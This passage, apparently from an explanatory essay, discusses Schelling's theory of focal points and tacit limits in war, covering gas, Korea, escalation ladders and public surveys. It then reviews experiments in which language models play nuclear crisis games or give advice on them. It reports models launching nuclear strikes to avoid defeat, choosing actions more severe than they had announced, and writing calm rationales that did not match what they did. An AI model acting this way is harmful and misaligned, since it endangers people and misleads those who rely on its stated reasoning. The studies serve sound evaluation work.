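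Llama 2 always coordinated with a copy of itself in this game, but only by choosing football in both roles, so the second player always got the worse outcome. It may have done this because it prefers whichever option comes first, the same preference that ruled out its smaller versions. GPT-4 matched its own copy in six rounds out of ten.

All these models are several generations old. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 games, most of them repeated. In coordination games, the models' rates ranged from 62 to 85 percent. These rates cover a whole category of games, so they don't show how much a conflict of interest hurts coordination. The options also had abstract names in random order, which left few cues other than the payoffs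 and the history of play.

The models differed far more in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting although both would be better off if both cooperated. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 percent. In a bargaining game where players divide a sum and get nothing if their demands total more than it, the models' average demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent. The more cooperative models did not demand less, so a developer can't infer from a model's cooperativeness how it will divide a sum. Nearly all the averages were no higher than half, which fits the idea of an equal split as a focal point, though an average of 40 percent could also come from widely varying demands.

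### What carries over from pure matching

People choose the nearer disc, the red slice or the equal split whether or not interests conflict, so learning these preferences helps a model in both kinds of game. But conflict changes how far a player can trust the partner to act on them. In Battle of the Sexes, a person's choice also depends on whether they expect the model to choose the option with the higher payoff for itself or for them, and small differences in payoff can change that expectation.

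Consistency is also much less useful when interests conflict. Copies of a model that always names the same flower will always match, but copies that always choose their own favourite in Battle of the Sexes never will. Agreement scores for these games therefore have to treat the two roles separately. If a share *p* of people in the first role and a share *q* of model runs in the second role choose football, they match with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). This probability can be very different if the people and the model swap roles.

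None of these tests compared how models coordinate on the same salient labels when payoffs are equal and when they are slightly unequal, which is the comparison that revealed the problem in people. A model might do better than people because it could work out that an extra 1 percent isn't worth the risk of failing to match. Or it might reason through the same levels of giving in and insisting as people do, and fail to match a partner who did the same.

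## How can limits in war arise without an agreement?

Two enemies can keep a war limited without negotiating if both fear a larger war and can see a line where each expects the other to stop. A tacit limit is a restriction on fighting that both sides observe without having agreed to it. Schelling thought that tacit limits work like focal points, so they tend to be simple and conspicuous rather than fair. This explains quite well where limits fall but less well why they hold, because fear of retaliation, shortages and military habits can also restrain an army.

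### Two armies and a river

Schelling tested the idea with another map puzzle. Two commanders each want as much land as possible, but both want to avoid a fight. Each secretly orders troops to a line on the map. The troops fight if the areas they claim overlap or leave a gap, so the commanders have to choose the same line. Over 60 percent of the people in each role chose a river. The 15 people who ignored it drew 14 different lines. The map also had roads, some of which might have divided the land more fairly, but nothing indicated which road to use.

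These results are less reassuring than Schelling made them sound. If a little over 60 percent of people in each role choose the river, both members of a random pair will choose it only about two times in five, and the other pairs will fight. Schelling warned that a failed first attempt could spoil the chance of any limit. Small conflicts of interest also weakened focal points in the experiments with discs and pies, which is another reason for caution.

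He also used the river to explain how a retreat can stop. An army that falls back to the river can make a stand there, and its enemy will expect it to. If it falls back a mile further, it has no obvious next place to stop, and the enemy may conclude that it will keep going. Similarly, if the advancing army pushes past the river, it looks like it is demanding everything.

### Why one violation can end a limit

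No court enforces a tacit limit, so it holds only if each side expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) gives a two-stage example of how this can happen. The table applies his payoffs to two countries that each decide whether to observe a limit.

| | Payoffs now | Payoffs later |
|---|---|---|
| Both observe the limit | 3 each | 5 each |
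| Only one observes it | 0 for that country, 5 for the other | 0 for that country, 4 for the other |
| Neither observes it | 2 each | 2 each |

If there were only the first stage, each country would do better to break the limit whatever the other did. The later stage has two Nash equilibria, one in which both observe the limit and one in which neither does. Suppose each country plans to observe the limit until the other breaks it. A country that breaks it in the first stage gets 5 instead of 3 then, a gain of 2, but gets 2 instead of 5 in the later stage, a loss of 3. The loss is larger than the gain, so neither country breaks the limit.

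The threat works only if the other side recognises the violation. If the other side treats an act as the end of the limit with probability *p*, the violator expects to lose 3*p*, which exceeds the gain of 2 only if *p* is above two-thirds. Bombing across a border river would probably meet that condition, but slightly heavier bombing on the near side probably would not. A series of small increases could remove a limit without any one of them seeming to break it.

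### "No gas" and "some gas"

Schelling expected limits in war to depend on differences of kind rather than degree, partly because enemies who are not talking can't settle questions of degree. His best example was poison gas, which the main European armies did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. They could in principle have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Some of those rules might have been fairer or more useful than a complete ban, but each raises questions about how much, where and when that a complete ban avoids.

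Schelling made the same argument about nuclear weapons in an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*. By the late 1950s, engineers could build nuclear weapons small enough for use on a battlefield, and some strategists saw them as just another kind of artillery. Schelling accepted that the physical difference was shrinking but thought this made the distinction between nuclear and other weapons more important. In his view, the distinction rested on a tradition of treating nuclear weapons as different. With a continuous range of sizes and uses, the only natural place to draw a line was at no use at all.

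Governments can strengthen or weaken such a tradition. Schelling thought that talks on banning nuclear tests would strengthen it, and that using nuclear explosives to move earth on building projects would weaken it. He also thought that the first use of nuclear weapons in a limited war would damage the tradition for every later war, so the United States should worry more about the precedent than about the island if it used them to defend Quemoy, a small island held by the Chinese Nationalists.

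The history of gas shows that a simple line isn't enough to limit a war. International agreements already prohibited poison weapons before the First World War, but Germany released chlorine at Ypres in 1915, and its enemies soon used gas too. In the 1930s, Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, both against enemies that couldn't retaliate with gas. The line was equally clear in all these cases. The limit in Europe was also not wholly tacit, since the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war.

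Fear of retaliation is the most obvious alternative explanation. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites a 1949 account in which Hitler decided against large-scale gas warfare mainly because the Allies might use gas on Germany. Military culture may also have mattered. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared gas with submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. Britain and Germany began the war with some restraint in all three, but the restraint lasted only for gas, which neither army much liked or had prepared to use. By contrast, the German navy saw the submarine as a valuable weapon against merchant ships, and the British air force had built its plans around bombers.

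Schelling's theory can accommodate much of this. Fear of retaliation explains why a country wants some limit, but it doesn't explain why the limit was no gas rather than a little. Salience explains that choice. Legro's account is harder to fit into the theory, because an army that dislikes gas may leave it unused whatever it expects the enemy to do, and then there is no coordination for a focal point to explain.

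### Limits in the Korean War

The Korean War began in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South. The United States led a United Nations force defending the South, and China joined the North that October. Schelling used the war as his main example of limited fighting between powers that could have done much more. The limits he pointed to were the coastline, the Yalu River on the Chinese border, the 38th parallel that had divided the two Koreas, and the fact that neither side used nuclear weapons. The table lists four limits, what the governments communicated about them, and other reasons for observing them.

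| Limit | What governments communicated | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| UN aircraft generally did not bomb China | President Truman said publicly that he did not intend to carry the war into China | Fear of war with the Soviet Union, and a need to keep bombers for Europe |
| Communist aircraft made no major attacks on UN bases in South Korea or Japan | No public promise | UN control of the air, and fighters with a short range |
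| The United States did not use nuclear weapons | Truman said in November 1950 that their use was under active consideration | Few suitable targets, and a stockpile meant mainly for war with the Soviet Union |
| Soviet pilots stayed over communist-held territory | Moscow hid their presence | A captured pilot would have exposed the Soviet role |

In every case a government had practical reasons for restraint, so we can't conclude from the war that salience alone was enough. The nuclear limit fits the idea of a shared expectation especially poorly, because American leaders repeatedly hinted that they might break it, and Eisenhower's administration seriously considered using nuclear weapons to end the war.

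The Soviet pilots show that secrecy can help preserve a limit. They flew fighters with Chinese or North Korean markings, and American officials knew about them from radio intercepts but kept quiet. Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that both governments hid their air war partly to avoid public pressure to escalate. This fits Schelling's view that enemies can find limits together, although the line between open and secret participation mattered because the two governments could see what was happening without their publics knowing.

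The armistice fits Schelling's theory less well. He described the 38th parallel as a powerful focus for a stalemate, and the fighting did settle near it. But when the communist side proposed the parallel as the boundary in 1951, the UN side insisted on the front line, which crossed the parallel at an angle. The negotiators could communicate and had a large army in place, and they chose the line that reflected their military position over the more famous one.

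### China's warning

The same parallel had failed as a limit in October 1950. After UN forces drove the North Koreans back, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. India passed the warning on, but many American officials thought that Panikkar was too sympathetic to Beijing and that China was bluffing. American troops crossed within days, and Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu on 19 October.

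The 38th parallel was easy to find on a map, but American officials misjudged what China would do if they crossed it. The two sides also understood the line differently, since Zhou Enlai had distinguished American troops from South Korean ones, which had already crossed. The historian Chen Jian argues in *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994) that Mao Zedong had favoured intervening well before the Americans reached the parallel. If so, respecting it might not have kept China out.

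In *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, Kilgour and Zagare (2007) give a general account of how such a misjudgement can lead to a limited war. In their model, a challenger decides whether to start a conflict. If it does, the defender can concede, respond at the same level or escalate. If the defender responds at the same level, the challenger can accept a limited conflict or escalate. If the challenger escalates, the defender can escalate too.

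Kilgour and Zagare assume that the challenger prefers the status quo to a limited conflict. If it knew the defender would fight back, it would not start, and if it knew the defender would concede, there would be no fighting. So limited conflict never occurs in their model when each side knows the other's preferences. It becomes possible when the challenger expects a concession, meets resistance, and then holds back because it fears the defender would match any escalation. They list Korea in 1950 among their examples. Their result does not cover wars in which the attacker wants a limited fight, which they note are easy to explain.

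In Kilgour and Zagare's model, limits hold mainly because of deterrence, but the model assumes a barrier that both sides already recognise. Both must know for certain whether anyone has crossed it, and crossing it must be a substantial escalation. The model doesn't try to explain where such barriers come from, which is the subject of Schelling's theory.

### Naming the line afterwards

Korea has a coast, a border river, a narrow "waist" and the 38th parallel. If the fighting had stopped at any of them, a historian could have called it the obvious place. Schelling himself mentioned the waist as a strong alternative to the parallel. Because focal point theory can explain so many outcomes afterwards, testing it requires predicting some of them beforehand.

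Schelling suggested identifying focal points before a war by asking people to write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they liked, with a prize if they all wrote the same one. He predicted that people who chose a weapon size or a list of permitted targets would match hardly anyone, while those who chose a simple limit, such as no use at all, would match much more often. He didn't report running this experiment. Its results might not carry over to war, because people playing for a prize have no military advantage to give up.

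Limits that held are also easier to notice than limits that failed. The avoidance of gas in Europe is a standard example, while the early restraint in bombing cities has been largely overshadowed by the bombing that followed. A fair test would list the conspicuous limits available at the start of many wars, then count how often armies kept to them. Legro's comparison does this for three limits in one war, and two of them failed. This result doesn't contradict Schelling, who said his analysis showed where to look for the terms of a tacit agreement and gave no estimate of how likely one was.

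### Ladders and firebreaks

Other strategists tried to map possible lines in advance. In *On Escalation* (1965), Herman Kahn described an escalation ladder, a list of actions in a conflict ordered by severity. His ladder had 44 rungs, from a crisis that neither side takes very seriously to all-out nuclear war. He divided the rungs into seven groups separated by six thresholds, one of which was the first use of nuclear weapons.

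A widely recognised gap of this kind is called a firebreak, after the strips of cleared land that stop forest fires from spreading. Moving up a rung within a group is a matter of degree, but crossing a firebreak changes what each side expects to happen next. A government can also declare a "red line" where no firebreak exists by saying what it will not tolerate.

The two sides in a war may not see the same rungs on an escalation ladder, though the ladder can suggest that they do. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) quote a definition of escalation as crossing a threshold that "one or more of the participants" consider significant. Crossing a threshold can be dangerous even if only one participant considers it significant, but a tacit limit requires at least two to recognize it. Kahn wrote his ladder from an American point of view, and an enemy might order the same actions differently.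 Some actions have no clear place on it. A cyberattack that causes a blackout could rank low because it involves no explosives or high because people die.

Kilgour and Zagare contrast this view of escalation as a series of choices with that of "spiral" theorists, who see it as largely outside anyone's control. If the spiral theorists are right, a firebreak may slow escalation without giving leaders a real chance to stop it.

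### Do people see a nuclear firebreak?

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans whether they preferred a nuclear or a conventional strike on an al-Qaeda target, and varied how likely each was to succeed. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. They concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by military usefulness.

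*Too brutal for war* had a rather different result. For the study, Allison and colleagues showed 1,046 American adults pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory during a conflict with Japan, in January 2023. The strikes varied at random in weapon, chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and casualties ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). Each person rated 20 strikes on a five-point scale and chose one from each pair. The table shows how each change affected approval when the other features stayed the same.

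| Change | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional | +0.06 |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| Massive instead of some casualties | −0.57 |
| 95 instead of 65 percent chance of success | +0.18 |

Even when a nuclear strike was more likely to succeed, people chose the non-nuclear alternative 76 percent of the time. Allison and colleagues suggest that their results may have differed from the earlier experiment's because their participants had more alternatives to choose from, saw cases where the nuclear option worked less well, and faced nuclear-armed enemies. The last reason may be important. In U.S. and Indian surveys reported in Lawfare, 37 to 54 percent supported nuclear use, even by other countries, against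 targets that had no nuclear weapons.

The largest gap in the table is between cluster munitions and chemical weapons. The gap between biological and nuclear weapons is much smaller, so these Americans seem to have had a firebreak around weapons of mass destruction in general, with nuclear weapons at the far end.

The participants' expectations about the enemy don't show the same gap. About 87 percent expected China to respond to a conventional attack with a significant counterattack, and about 88 percent expected this after a chemical attack. They were slightly more likely to expect it after a biological attack than after a nuclear one. The approval ratings record what people themselves would accept, much like answers to the "pick" instruction in a matching game. Schelling's theory depends more on what each side expects of the other.

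A strong dislike of nuclear weapons could also come from moral revulsion, which political scientists call the nuclear taboo. Allison and colleagues trace this idea to Price and Tannenwald, who argued in 1996 that rational calculation could not fully explain why states had not used such powerful weapons. For instance, the United States did not use them in the Vietnam War, although North Vietnam had none to use in return. A moral taboo would restrain a country even if its enemy did not share it, whereas a tacit limit should weaken once either side expects the other to abandon it.

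One finding from *Atomic Aversion* supports Schelling more than the paper's conclusion suggests. According to Allison and colleagues, the main reason Americans gave for opposing nuclear use was fear of a precedent that would lead to nuclear strikes on the United States. Press and colleagues rightly treat this as a calculation of consequences. The tradition of non-use that Schelling describes rests on this kind of calculation, and using a nuclear weapon sets a precedent only if others already see first use as crossing a line.

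### The cyber threshold

Cyberattacks make it possible to separate the means of an attack from its effects. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider describe such an experiment in Good Authority. Almost 1,100 Americans each read about an attack on critical US infrastructure. It was a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear attack, and caused financial losses, deaths or radioactive fallout. When thousands of Americans died, these shares supported airstrikes in return:

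| Means of attack | Support for airstrikes (%) |
|---|---|
| Cyber | 42 |
| Conventional | 55 |
| Nuclear | 62 |

If the number of deaths were all that mattered, the three figures would be about equal. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may find it hard to imagine a deadly cyberattack, or may see it as less frightening and harder to trace. They report a statistically significant difference between cyber and physical attacks overall, but the 13-point gap in the table is less certain. About 120 people would have read each of the nine versions of the story, so the margin of error on the gap would be nearly as large as the gap. *Responding to Uncertainty* cites their 2019 article for the general finding that people support retaliation less after cyberattacks than after physical attacks with equal effects.

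A cyber firebreak may exist because cyberattacks are hard to attribute. *Responding to Uncertainty* separated the effect of attribution from that of cyber means by varying how certain people could be about the attacker and how soon they found out. It concludes that covertness affected support for retaliation more than either the means or the effects of an attack. If so, the firebreak could disappear when investigators identify attackers quickly.

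The World's *ladder theory part ii* (2022) describes a study by Leal and Musgrave in which people still wanted harsher retaliation for cyberattacks that did more harm. The relationship was uneven, and billions of dollars in damage led to about the same response as several deaths.

Crisis games also suggest that people show restraint. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports that players acting as Chinese leaders tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically. In a survey that presented 800 people with the same kind of crisis, about 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent chose offensive escalation. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game with 580 players in which cyber weapons could threaten the systems that control nuclear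 forces. Fear of such an attack did not lead players straight to nuclear use, but confidence in their own cyber weapons encouraged more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

However, restraint doesn't always reflect a shared limit. A player may ignore a cyberattack because it did little damage or because nobody is sure who launched it. Schneider (2018) found no evidence from war games that cyber operations work well as signals, partly because the target has trouble linking an effect to a deliberate action. A target that can't make that link is unlikely to learn a rule from the attack. The Atlantic Council adds that the evidence of restraint comes from everyday competition between states, and that there is no comparable evidence that cyber operations are safe during a military crisis.

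### What a tacit limit needs

The theory and the cases together suggest five conditions:

- Both sides prefer the limited war to a larger one, and can bear to lose it rather than break the limit.
- Both recognise the same line and can tell when someone has crossed it.
- No other line nearby would serve equally well.
- Each expects the other to respond to a crossing, at a cost greater than the gain.
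- Leaders control their own forces and can tell the enemy when a crossing was a mistake.

Governments can prepare for limits before a war. Schelling recommended keeping communication channels open and settling in advance who would send and receive messages, because in a nuclear war a delay of twelve hours might be too long. Even a one-sided statement could help. If one of his parachutists had casually mentioned during the flight that he would head for the highest hill, both would remember it after they jumped, even if the other had thought the idea stupid.

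But a government may not want to prepare limits in advance. Schelling pointed out that the United States would be more willing to answer a local attack with nuclear weapons if it trusted both sides to keep the exchange limited. The Soviet Union could therefore have a reason to refuse to discuss limits, since the United States would be less likely to use nuclear weapons if it doubted that the war could be contained.

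## Do language models respect limits in simulated crises?

Language models generally recognise the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, but whether they respect it depends heavily on how the simulation works. In one simulation, GPT-5.2 escalated to at least a limited nuclear strike in all eight of its games with a deadline. When other researchers asked the same model for advice on single decisions, it recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers.

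Neither result shows by itself whether the model would observe a tacit limit, because a model can cross a line for three different reasons:

- It did not see the line.
- It saw the line but did not expect the other side to observe it.
- It saw the line and judged that crossing it was worthwhile.

A model that crosses a limit because it doesn't recognize it could perhaps learn where people draw it. A model that crosses because it distrusts its opponent might stop if it had better grounds for trust. But teaching a model more about human focal points would probably not help if it crosses because it expects to gain, since it already recognizes the limit.

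### Early wargames

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Eight agents each led a country through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 possible actions (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed some escalation. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some justified their actions by the advantage of striking first. That argument fits the second explanation, since striking first matters most to a player who expects an attack, but the experiment measured escalation in general, not whether models would keep to a limit.

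The same year, Lamparth and others compared models with national security experts in a US–China wargame. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, so it could not test whether the models would respect a nuclear firebreak. Later researchers used newer models, recorded what each model expected its opponent to do, and repeated questions to see whether the answers were stable.

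### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. All three models now have more capable successors.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from an escalation ladder of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored each action, with 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but showed the models only the names and descriptions, so they had to judge for themselves which steps on the ladder were large.

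The table shows how often each model reached three levels, as a percentage of the sides it played.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

At least one side reached the first of these levels in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). Each model played 14 sides, so the percentages in the first column represent 12, 11 and 9 sides, or 32 in total. Both sides must therefore have reached that level in 12 of those 20 games, and only one side in the other eight.

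These figures somewhat overstate the models' willingness to use nuclear weapons. Payne counts every action scoring 450 or more as "tactical use", but two of the actions above that level are threats to attack cities. He notes that models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. King's College London's news release about the experiment, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, describes the 95 percent as threats of nuclear strikes.

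The figures also include accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the simulation would replace it with one that was one to three steps higher, so a threat of a nuclear strike could become an actual strike. Accidents caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those games and several tactical strikes in the other. Gemini 3 Flash chose strategic nuclear war in the third. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the headlines about the experiment, takes its title from this count.

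### What the rules rewarded

On each turn, the side that chose the action with the higher score gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores. A side won outright if its lead grew large enough. Otherwise, the side ahead at the end won. A side that launched a limited nuclear strike (450) therefore gained territory against one that launched a major conventional attack (80). Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but victory depended on territory, not on destroyed cities.

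Payne's game gave players little reason to accept defeat rather than break a limit. One side's territorial gain was the other's loss and every game had a winner, so if both sides observed a limit, the one that was behind would still lose. In some scenarios, players were also told that defeat would end their government.

The scoring also included a firebreak. Until someone used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities scored 350, the same as an ordinary nuclear threat. After that, it scored 850. If one side threatened cities and the other made an ordinary nuclear threat, neither would gain ground before the first nuclear use, but afterward the side threatening cities would gain from a 500-point gap. Payne included this rule to preserve the importance of first use, but it also gave a player who planned to threaten cities a reason to use a small nuclear weapon first. It is unclear from the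 paper whether the models knew this.

Accidents made any limit harder to maintain, because only the side that had the accident knew it was one, while the opponent saw what looked like a deliberate violation. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of games, and some models planned to exploit the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given them.

The players could have used their public announcements to propose a limit, but the announcements were least reliable where a limit would have mattered most. At low levels of escalation, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. In the middle range, which includes the first use of nuclear weapons, its actions went further than its announcements 70 percent of the time.

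The rules were at least fixed in advance, whereas in more open-ended wargames a language model may also decide what each action leads to. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that this refereeing can itself produce escalation, in which case the players' choices would only partly explain it.

### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn maximum, and twelve had to end within 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between the two conditions. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against the other models and reached the level of a limited nuclear strike only once in six attempts, counting both sides of a game it played against itself. With a deadline, it played eight games, all against other models, reaching that level in every game and winning six.

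In one of those games, the side with more territory after turn 15 would win all of a disputed mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a limited strike and won. This looks like a clear case of the third explanation. A final turn also removes the usual reason to observe a limit, because the opponent cannot retaliate afterward.

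Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, both leaders were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and another included the statement that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. A model that followed these hints might have crossed the line even without a deadline.

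### How the models described the line

According to Payne, all three models treated the first use of nuclear weapons as different in kind from conventional fighting. The distinction was easy to recognize because all ten nuclear options had "nuclear" in their names. Still, the fact that the models recognized it makes the first explanation unlikely in this simulation.

The models more often discussed nuclear use as a tool than as something forbidden. After one side had used nuclear weapons, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that this "changes the strategic calculus but does not end it". Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly escalated to threatening cities and stopped there, explaining that the threat showed resolve "without actually using strategic weapons". Payne concludes that the models' firebreak was between limited nuclear use and all-out nuclear war rather than at first use.

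A Heritage Foundation (2026) issue brief also suggests that a nuclear war might stay limited. It reports that limited nuclear use did not automatically lead to all-out war in a tabletop exercise or in later simulations. However, the simulations used a language model trained on data from the exercise, so they are not independent evidence.

It is harder to say whether the models in Payne's games were observing tacit limits or just following their own habits. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game lasted all 40 turns. That restraint may have been GPT-5.2's habit rather than a shared limit, because GPT-5.2 showed similar restraint in games without a deadline against Claude Sonnet 4, even after Claude had used nuclear weapons. If GPT-5.2's restraint had depended on Claude's, it should have ended then.

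Claude Sonnet 4 never started an all-out nuclear war, but no opponent started one against it. All three such wars occurred in games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. We therefore can't tell whether Claude would have kept to this limit against an opponent that broke it.

The models' predictions are the best evidence for the second explanation, because each model recorded them before choosing its action. Near the end of one game, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, partly to match what it called the opponent's "likely expanded nuclear move". On the same turn, its opponent, Gemini 3 Flash, predicted that GPT-5.2 would keep to conventional weapons. GPT-5.2 also wrote that it was losing on territory, so distrust was probably not its only reason. Counting the first uses that came after a model predicted its opponent was about to do the same would show how often distrust could have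 played a part.

Crossing the line seldom made the other side back down. By one of the paper's counts, opponents de-escalated after only 4 of 28 actions at or above the level of a limited strike. By another, they did so 18 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, although models sometimes returned to less violent actions.

### Advice on single decisions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asks models for a recommendation instead of putting them in a continuing game. It contains 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Scale AI announced the results in December in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). In the escalation scenarios, a model advises one of the nine nuclear-armed states and chooses from five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening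 nuclear force, or using nuclear force. There are no correct answers, and the main score is the share of answers that recommend either nuclear option.

The researchers asked each question five times and shuffled the options every time. The table gives the percentage of answers in each category. Its last column shows how often the same question produced both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations.

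| Model | No escalation | Conventional threat or use | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Questions with mixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 | 42 | 20 | 0.8 | 42 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55 | 36 | 8 | 0.7 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58 | 29 | 11 | 1.9 | 13 |
| GLM-4.7 | 32 | 45 | 22 | 1.0 | 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 | 48 | 15 | under 0.01 | 21 |
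| Llama 4 Maverick | 40 | 50 | 9 | 0.7 | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45 | 39 | 15 | 0.9 | 27 |

These models seem to have a firebreak at the first use of nuclear weapons. Averaged over all eight models, 23 percent of answers recommended threatening conventional force and 19 percent recommended using it, while 14 percent recommended threatening nuclear force and less than 1 percent recommended using it. A general tendency to avoid violence would not explain why the gap between threat and use is so much larger for nuclear force.

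In one answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned about the line directly. It was advising the United States after conventional Chinese strikes had destroyed half of the US nuclear arsenal. It rejected a nuclear strike because that would cross the nuclear threshold and might lead to uncontrolled nuclear war, and recommended a nuclear threat to establish a "red line" instead. The first explanation doesn't apply here. But we can't use the benchmark to distinguish the other two, because the opponent never moves and the models don't have to predict what it will do.

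The recommendations also depended on which country the model was advising. Nuclear threats or use made up 31 percent of the answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that countries have different nuclear doctrines, so some of this variation may be reasonable. Still, a tacit limit would be harder to maintain if the models advising two adversaries placed it at different points.

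Another obstacle is that the same model often changed its answer. All five of a model's answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 mixed nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations on 42 percent of these questions, so an opponent who had seen one of its answers could not safely predict the next.

Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the crisis threatened the country's survival and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. When the sentences described a strategic strike, three models recommended nuclear options 4 to 8 percentage points more often. When they described a tactical strike, only DeepSeek-V3.2 showed a clear increase. The researchers found little evidence that models distinguish between the two kinds of strike. This result doesn't refute Payne's idea of a higher firebreak, because the benchmark has only one option for nuclear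 use and doesn't test whether models would stop after a limited strike.

GPT-5.2 rarely recommended nuclear use in the benchmark but often reached that level in Payne's games. A game gives a model more chances to cross the line, but this explains only a little of the difference. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average. A model that used nuclear weapons on 1 percent of its turns would do so at least once in about 15 percent of such games, and GPT-5.2's rate in the benchmark was far below 1 percent. The scoring, the deadlines, the accidents and the rising violence of the earlier turns must account for most of the difference.

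### Models and students in the same crises

Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers, and they recommend that future researchers ask experts the same questions. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares models with humans, although the humans were students. Groups of them played governments and organisations in four simulations, which covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. In each round, they chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from three to six options. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, received the same briefings and options.

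In the first round, Grok 4.1 made the same choice as the students least often, 25 percent of the time, and Gemini 3 most often, 54 percent. In the second round, the models matched the students 16 to 33 percent of the time. Random choice would match them 17 to 33 percent of the time, depending on the number of options, so the models did little or no better than chance in that round.

This is only weak evidence against shared expectations, because the human data are limited. There were 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second, which suggests that only one group of students played each role. Two groups of students might also have disagreed about half the time.

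Every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round, and the students escalated too. The models' written rationales still emphasised stability, cooperation and reducing risk, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on what a model writes about its motives. The simulations had no clearly marked line for both sides to observe, so their results can't be used to distinguish between the three explanations.

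### An enemy that cannot retaliate

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes closest to isolating the third explanation. Nine models advised a country, Alpha, on the final round of a conflict that had been escalating for nine rounds. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, so its opponent, Beta, could neither launch first nor retaliate. The prompt made clear which action was a nuclear launch and that launching would win the game. A model that recommended launching therefore could not have failed to recognize the action as nuclear or feared that Beta would launch first.

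The table shows how often, in percent, four of the models recommended a launch when Alpha was losing, level or winning. When Alpha was winning, it would have won without launching. All columns except the last are for prompts in English.

| Model | Losing | Level | Winning | Winning, prompt in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 | 0 |
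| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 53 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

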